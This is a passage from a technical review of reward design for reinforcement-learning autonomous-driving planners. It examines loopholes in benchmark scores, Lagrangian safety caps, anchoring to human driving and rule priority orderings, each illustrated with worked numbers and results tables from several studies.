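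The 99% figure probably comes from training scenes, which the planner had already seen. Before RL, nearly 4% of its plans on the test scenes left the road. Nearly all plans can thus meet a threshold tuned on familiar scenes during training, while some still fail on other scenes.

Ma and colleagues judged both of their changes only by PDMS and its components. Sheng and colleagues also report an EPDMS of 88.8, with good scores for direction (99.6) and lane keeping (97.8). These scores suggest that the bonus did not lead to wrong-way driving. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their training gives the policy little chance to learn to recover from its own mistakes.

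### Two loopholes in a score from human raters

A reward based on human judgement can have gaps too. Waymo's WOD-E2E benchmark scores a plan by how close it comes to paths that human raters have graded. Before training a policy on this score, Lu, Huang and colleagues identified two ways the policy could exploit it (*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The score checks the plan's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the plan could stray from the rated paths between those times. It also uses the best match among up to three rated paths, so the policy could learn just the well-rated path that is easiest to copy.

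They closed the first loophole by checking the position every second from 1 to 5 s. For the second, they replaced the best match with a weighted sum over all the rated paths, in which the weights depend only on the raters' grades:

weight of a path = exp(τ × its grade) ÷ sum of exp(τ × grade) over all the paths

Suppose raters gave two very different paths grades of 9 and 6. Under the original rule, copying the worse path exactly earns 6 points, two thirds of what the better one earns. With τ = 0.3, the weights are 0.71 and 0.29, so copying the better path earns 6.4 points and copying the worse one earns 1.7. Because the policy can't influence the weights, it gains much less by copying the easier path.

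On 100 held-out driving sequences, the planner scored 7.70 before RL and 7.99 after RL on the original score. Changing the weighting alone raised the result to 8.15, checking more positions alone gave 7.97, and the best combination of the two gave 8.21. The same 100 sequences were used to choose τ and the training checkpoint, so 8.21 is probably a little too high.

These results support the new weighting but provide almost no evidence about the extra positions, because the final test still used the original score, which covers only 3 and 5 s. The test could not have detected whether a planner had learned to stray at other times, or whether the extra positions corrected this. The researchers could have settled the question with their existing data by measuring how far the plans strayed at 1, 2 and 4 s.

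Testing on held-out sequences caught another problem in one version of the training. The score on the training sequences kept rising, to 8.16, while the held-out score fell. Lu and colleagues call this a standard sign of reward hacking. Overfitting is at least as likely, because there were only 338 training sequences and a policy that had found a general loophole in the score should have been able to use it on new sequences too.

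### DriveReward's terms for commands and traffic rules

PDMS gives a high score to a car that drives safely past its exit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, added two terms to cover such cases. Command following is 1 if the plan ends close enough, sideways, to where the human driver ended up, and 0 otherwise. Legality is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 if the plan does neither. A small vision-language model predicts both from the camera image, and the reward becomes

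NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C + 2·CF + 2·LG) ÷ 16

where CF is command following and LG is legality. The new terms are part of the weighted average, so a plan that runs a red light but is otherwise perfect still scores 14 ÷ 16 = 0.875. EPDMS, which uses a gate for red lights, would give it 0. In Chen and colleagues' version, running the light costs as much as losing 40% of the progress, so a policy could still come out ahead by running it if stopping cost more than that.

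The predictions are also limited by the quality of their labels. The model matched the legality labels 97.6% of the time, but those labels came from a larger vision-language model. Most of the paths in the data broke no rule, so a model that always predicted "legal" would have scored well too.

Chen and colleagues trained three planners with and without the new terms. Adding the terms raised the collision score by 0.2 to 0.5 points and the TTC score by 0.5 to 1.6, and lowered progress by 0.2 to 0.8. PDMS rose by 0 to 0.6 points. Oddly, terms for commands and traffic rules mainly improved the collision and TTC scores. They may have made the planners more cautious in general, or the cause may simply be that they reduced the weight of progress from 42% to 31%.

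Unlike the other trials, this one includes a test in continuous driving. The researchers trained a planner for Bench2Drive with different rewards and let it drive the benchmark's routes:

| Training | Driving Score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| RL on PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| RL on PDMS with the new terms | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

Reinforcement learning on PDMS raised the Driving Score by almost 15 points, so its gains clearly carried over to continuous driving. The new terms added another 2.1 points, less than the usual variation between runs of the same planner. Comfort fell sharply on the benchmark's own measure in both cases, even though both rewards include a comfort term. The pass-or-fail comfort check in PDMS is so easy to satisfy that it did little to prevent this.

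The results don't include how often the planners ran red lights or ignored commands. The Driving Score covers red lights among other infractions, but without separate counts readers can't tell whether the two new terms changed the behaviour they targeted.

### How many terms a reward should have

The argument for adding reward terms is that nothing in training preserves behaviour the reward leaves out. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trained a planner without any human driving to copy, so the reward had to cover all the desired behaviour. Safety terms alone gave an EPDMS of 72.0, and adding progress raised it to 82.4. *Driving is a Game* (2025) found that changing the weights of its planner's reward made little difference, while removing a term clearly hurt performance, and removing progress hurt it most. Pan and colleagues had similarly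 found that omitting or replacing a goal does more harm than giving it too little weight.

Both results concern rewards with large omissions, such as no incentive to move. The case for adding a seventh or eighth term is weaker. CARE-Drive's extra penalties duplicated existing gates and seem to have prevented a few collisions but caused more departures from the road. Adding a term to a weighted average also reduces the relative weight of the others. DriveReward's additions cut comfort's share of the total weight from 17% to 12.5%, and comfort in continuous driving got slightly worse. Every term needs a weight or threshold, which designers usually choose by looking at the benchmark score.

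Making an existing term more fine-grained is often a better first step than adding another. For example, the TTC term in PDMS does not score the wide path higher for its extra room. A graded margin fixes this without adding another objective to balance, provided that it measures the motion passengers and other road users actually experience. Zhu and colleagues tried continuous comfort scores, but these were still computed only from the smoothed motion.

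Adding a measure to the reward also makes it less useful as an independent test. When driving direction was not part of the reward, a falling direction score could show that a planner had got worse in a way training ignored. Once direction is part of the reward, a high score shows mainly that the planner has learned to satisfy that rule. A designer who adds every available measure to the reward therefore needs new measures to check the result, such as the separate comfort measure that revealed the rough ride in the DriveReward trial.

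## Trials of constraints and anchors to human driving

Designers can leave the reward unchanged and limit how a policy may increase it. They can cap a measured harm, keep the policy close to a reference such as human driving, or rank rules so that minor ones cannot outweigh major ones.

### A cap on a safety cost

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the reward from a safety cost, such as the number of collisions per drive. It looks for the policy with the

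highest average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

where d is the cap. The most common method, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), combines the two into one objective,

reward − λ × (cost − d)

and adjusts the penalty weight λ during training:

new λ = λ + step size × (cost − d), but never below 0

Suppose the cap is 0.02 collisions per drive, λ is 10 and the step size is 50. If the policy collides in 5% of drives, λ rises to 10 + 50 × 0.03 = 11.5. If the collision rate then drops to 1%, λ falls to 11.0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned penalty weight for violations. The policy breaks the cap if λ reacts too slowly and becomes over-cautious if λ reacts too strongly.

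Constraints are attractive mainly because they let engineers choose a collision rate instead of a weight. Under PDMS, a policy can score higher by taking a 42% crash risk when the only alternative is to stand still. A 1% cap on collisions prevents the policy from taking such risks routinely, however much progress the car would gain.

But the cap applies to an average, so a policy that never collides in 95% of scenes and collides 20% of the time in the other 5% still meets a 1% cap. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a single λ usually makes a policy too cautious in safe situations and leaves it unsafe in hazardous ones. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one alternative, learning a different λ for each situation.

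Very low caps are also hard to enforce. If the cap is one collision in 10,000 drives and each update uses 1,000 drives, a policy exactly at the cap has no collisions in about 90% of updates. λ falls slightly in each of those updates and rises nine times as far in an update with one collision.

### Constrained training on recorded traffic

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) compares five constrained methods on scenes from Waymo and nuPlan recordings, simulated so that other road users react to the car. The reward is mainly for progress and reaching the destination. The cost is 2 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The table shows averages over 1,000 Waymo scenes.

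| Method | Cost | Reached destination | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 | 88% | 16% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 | 81% | 20% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 | 67% | 36% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 82% | 22% |
| P3O | 1.96 | 89% | 12% |

TRPO-PID has the lowest cost and the lowest success rate. Hesitation probably explains few of its failures, although the pattern looks like over-caution, a recognised problem with these methods. About as many of its drives left the road (36%) as failed to arrive (33%). If each departure incurred the cost once, departures account for 0.72 of the total cost of 1.15, which leaves 0.43 for collisions, compared with 1.68 for CPO by the same calculation. TRPO-PID seems to have replaced collisions with departures, as Abouelazm and colleagues' risk term did, and the cost function weights the two equally.

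PPO-Lagrangian's result on nuPlan is a more likely case of over-caution, since 28% of its drives failed to arrive but only 9% left the road. OnCRPO arrived 92% of the time there at almost the same cost (1.56 against 1.57), so a low cost did not require that much caution.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya then gave each policy a prediction of how soon a violation might occur. On Waymo, this cut PPO-Lagrangian's cost to 1.54 and raised its success rate to 90%. On nuPlan, TRPO-PID's success rate rose from 52% to 71%, but its cost more than doubled, from 2.49 to 5.17. The comparison includes no policy trained without a cap, so it doesn't show how much the cap itself helped.

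A safety limit does not have to slow the car down. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained policies to cross simulated junctions without traffic lights. One network estimates the future cost of each action, and a correction step moves the action towards the safe range if that estimate is too high. They report fewer collisions and more efficient crossings than the baselines. In their formula, however, only cost above the limit affects λ, so λ can rise but never fall, which could make a policy more cautious the longer it trains.

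*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) classes caps on average cost as soft constraints, which can still allow violations, especially early in training or in unfamiliar traffic. Hard constraints block an unsafe action before the car carries it out, as the TTC check on cars joining a platoon does.

### Blind spots that a cap inherits

A cap limits only what the cost measures. If the cost is the share of time that TTC is below 2 s, tailgating at equal speed has a cost of 0, just as a TTC reward does not penalize it. λ then falls to 0, and the reward for progress determines the gap. A stricter cap would not help, because a cost of 0 satisfies every cap. Running a red light likewise has a cost of 0 in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's study. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained RL merely shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to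 specifying constraints and weights.

Under a 1% cap on collision rate, rates of 0.1% and 0.9% are equally acceptable. If a policy can make more progress by colliding more often, training will therefore tend to raise its collision rate to the cap.

### Anchoring actions or visited situations

Anchors do not require the designer to list every possible harm. Laidlaw and colleagues tested them in the simulation where policies rewarded for average speed had blocked an on-ramp. They anchored policies to a standard model of human driving and defined the true reward as the negative of total commuting time.

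The experiments compared penalties for choosing different actions from the reference policy with penalties for reaching different situations. The second kind is harder to compute because it requires a separate network that learns to tell the trained policy's driving from the reference policy's. The more easily the network can tell them apart, the larger the penalty. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method and the χ² measure of distance.

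| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Human driving model, no training | −2.28 |
| Average speed, no anchor | −57.38 |
| Anchor on actions | −1.29 |
| Anchor on visited situations | −2.18 |
| Anchor on situations and actions together | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without an anchor, the result was 25 times worse than the human model's. The combined anchor prevented this and achieved 84% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. The anchor on actions achieved 73%, so the choice between the two mattered much less than having an anchor.

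Anchoring only the visited situations barely improved on the human model. When Laidlaw and colleagues measured distance with KL divergence instead, the median for this anchor was better (−1.34), but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

A simulation of insulin dosing showed the weakness of anchoring actions more clearly. The anchor on actions left the policy slightly worse than its reference, while the combined anchor reduced the loss by a third. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

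Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weights by looking at the true reward, which a driving engineer cannot do. They also found that anchors on visited situations tended to work over a wider range of weights, so a bad guess does less harm.

Most anchored driving planners keep each plan close to a reference, which is similar to anchoring actions. Qwen-Drive's training rewarded single plans for staying near the recorded path. In playback, its successive plans kept speeding up the car, which the reward could not penalise because training never reached those situations.

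### ReCogDrive's imitation weight

Li and colleagues tried three weights for the imitation term in ReCogDrive's RL objective.

| Imitation weight | PDMS | Collisions | Drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 86.8 | 98.3 | 95.1 | 81.1 |
| 0.001 | 85.9 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 78.9 |
| 0.01 | 89.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 83.5 |
| 0.1 | 88.6 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 83.4 |

With the smallest weight on the imitation term, the planner ended up worse than before RL, which Li and colleagues call a training collapse. PDMS was the reward and it fell, so this was not proxy gaming. The imitation term was preventing unstable learning, which is useful but different from keeping a policy from raising its score in harmful ways.

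Li and colleagues selected the weight by PDMS, which does not measure side effects such as the heading jitter that Zhu and colleagues later measured. A weight of 0.1 might have produced smoother plans with a PDMS one point lower. Measuring jitter, lane keeping and continuous driving at all three weights would show whether a stronger anchor reduces these side effects.

### Plans that do not fit the other road users

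A path can be common in human driving and still be wrong for the traffic around it. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, address this in offline RL, which trains a policy from fixed recordings without a simulator. The policy relies on a learned estimate of how good each plan is, and that estimate is unreliable for plans unlike those in the recordings. Their October 2026 method, ICDP, measures how unusual it is to replace the recorded path with a new one:

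log(P(recorded path) ÷ P(new path)) + log(P(others' motion given recorded path) ÷ P(others' motion given new path))

Suppose the car waited at a junction while another vehicle drove through. In similar recordings, 60% of drivers waited and 40% went. The other vehicle drove straight through in 60% of the cases where the driver waited, but in only 1% of those where the driver went. If the plan is to go instead, the first term is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.4 and the second is log(0.6 ÷ 0.01) = 4.1. The second term would therefore penalise the plan heavily, whereas an anchor on the car's own path would barely penalise it.

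ICDP estimates the second term with two classifiers, one given everyone's paths and one given only the car's. It also keeps an ordinary imitation term and a penalty for unusual paths. Selim and colleagues compared ICDP with imitation and unconstrained offline RL, using the same network and training data. The table gives their nuPlan scores.

| Test scenes | Imitation | Unconstrained RL | ICDP |
|---|---|---|---|
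| Hard, replayed traffic | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Hard, reacting traffic | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Random, replayed traffic | 92.0 | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Random, reacting traffic | 82.7 | 83.0 | 86.3 |

ICDP's advantage over unconstrained RL was largest in reacting traffic, where compatibility with other road users matters most. Each figure averages ten versions saved during training, with standard deviations of about 0.5 to 2 points. These deviations do not measure how much results would differ between separate training runs. Selim and colleagues also drove a full-size truck on a snow-covered track, but those trials provide only qualitative evidence.

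The method stops a policy from relying on implausible combinations of movements, but it also rules out some plans that would have worked. In the junction example, other vehicles rarely drove through when the driver went first, perhaps because they yielded. Going first might therefore have been safe, but the method penalises it because the recorded vehicle did not yield.

### TOAD's anchored search

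TOAD's run-time search allows a more direct comparison between anchored and unanchored optimisation. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use the objective

predicted score − 0.5 × (distance from the planner's plan)² − 0.05 × comfort violations

The distance compares accelerations and turning rates with those of the anchor, which is the planner's own plan, not a human's. Each round samples 64 candidates and keeps the best eight, and the next round samples around those eight.

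Removing the anchor lowered EPDMS on a validation set by 4.5 points for the planner DrivoR and 4.1 points for the planner iPad. Even with the anchor, iPad's score peaked after five rounds and then declined, because the predicted score only approximates the true one. The direction scores that Zhu and colleagues measured for TOAD also suggest that the anchor helps, although the paths they compared differed in other ways too.

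An anchor does not protect a planner from a search that uses a bad predictor. When Xu and colleagues replaced DrivoR's predictor with one trained only on a fixed set of paths, the planner's EPDMS fell from 54.6 to 24.7. Two further safeguards brought it back to 54.2. The search stopped early if confidence in the best candidates dropped too far, and the car used the new path only if the planner's own predictor also preferred it. Even with these safeguards, the search no longer improved the planner.

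In continuous driving on the HUGSIM simulator, the anchored search improved DrivoR's collision score on all four datasets. DrivoR's overall score rose on three datasets and fell from 44.2 to 42.8 on the fourth, where the car completed less of its route. Xu and colleagues did not report an unanchored search on HUGSIM, so these results are stronger evidence for TOAD as a whole than for the anchor.

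### Priority orderings

A strict priority ordering compares plans on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. The layered reward in RefineDrive approximates this ordering with a large bonus. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) builds the ordering into a learned driving policy. The policy discards actions rule by rule, so a lower-priority rule cannot restore an action that an earlier rule discarded.

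An earlier paper with the same main title, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), points out that under a strict priority order, the smallest gain on the first priority outweighs any gain on the second. If standing still carries a collision risk of 0.100% and driving carries 0.101%, the car stays parked. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) therefore sets thresholds of acceptable risk for the high-priority rules and uses the lower-priority rules to choose among policies that meet those thresholds. As with a cap, risk below the threshold is again allowed. Someone also has to choose the priority order. *ScenicRules* (2026) starts with an initial order and swaps pairs of rule groups whenever a swap improves agreement with human preferences.

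Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (July 2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, ranked safety above traffic rules, comfort and efficiency. Their planner solves an optimisation problem ten times a second and does not learn, so the work tests the ordering but not its effect on training. The planner squares each violation and multiplies it by a weight, which ranges from 10⁸ for safety down to 1 for efficiency. A safety violation of 0.0001 therefore receives a penalty of 10⁸ × 0.0001² = 1, the same as an efficiency violation of 1. For this reason, Hajieghrary and colleagues describe the ordering as a bias and not as strict priority.

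They place headway in the lowest tier, below comfort. Their simple headway formula reacts to nearby vehicles in any direction, and the low weight limits the harm this does. Ranking the rules does not correct the formula, however, and the poor measurement left following distance with the least protection.

### Closeness to a recorded human as a proxy

Hajieghrary and colleagues also object to rules that score a car by its distance from the recorded human's path. Suppose the human drove in the left lane of an empty road and the planner drives identically in the right lane. The two drives score the same on every safety, traffic and comfort rule, but the planner fails a rule that requires the car to stay within 2.4 m of the human's path. A replay of the human's drive gets a perfect score on such a rule, however badly the human drove.

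In 150 Waymo scenes, the planner averaged 10.1 points below the human replay on two path rules, but only 0.04 points below it on 16 safety and traffic rules. If all 25 rules had equal weight, the two path rules would lower the planner's total by 0.8 points. Improving by one point on all 16 safety and traffic rules would add only 0.64, so the planner would still rank below the human replay despite driving better.

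The near-tie on safety is less certain. Compliance with the speed limit and with two rules about staying on suitable surfaces fell by 2.1 to 2.9 points, mainly in scenes where the planner's driving differed most from the human's. The average is also insensitive, because almost any driver scores close to 100 on rules that seldom apply.

The objection applies directly to rewards for staying near one recorded path, such as Qwen-Drive's. It is weaker against an anchor to a policy trained on many drivers. If half of those drivers would take one lane and half the other, the policy can give both lanes similar probability, and the anchor need not penalise either.

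### The cost of staying close to human driving

An anchor to typical human driving also discourages driving better than humans do. In the 2019 car-following study by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, the most common headway was about 1.3 s. If headways are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.4 s, shifting the average to 2 s gives a χ² distance of about 20, and so does shifting it to 0.6 s. The anchor therefore penalises a safer following distance as much as severe tailgating. At that distance, with a correlation of 0.8 between the metric and the true reward, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem would guarantee an improvement in the true reward only if the metric rose by more than 2.7 standard deviations.

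The performance losses measured so far are moderate. In the traffic simulation, the best anchor reduced the achievable improvement by 16%, and ReCogDrive scored one PDMS point lower with its strongest imitation weight than with its best setting. ICDP's scores also fell when either of its two anchors was too strong. These losses are acceptable if the alternative is a policy that blocks an on-ramp, but they would matter more for a planner meant to be much safer than the people it learned from.

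Designers can reduce the conflict by choosing a better reference, such as one trained only on drivers who keep at least a 2 s headway. They would still need a metric to select those drivers, but using it to filter recordings is less likely to lead to gaming than using it as a reward.
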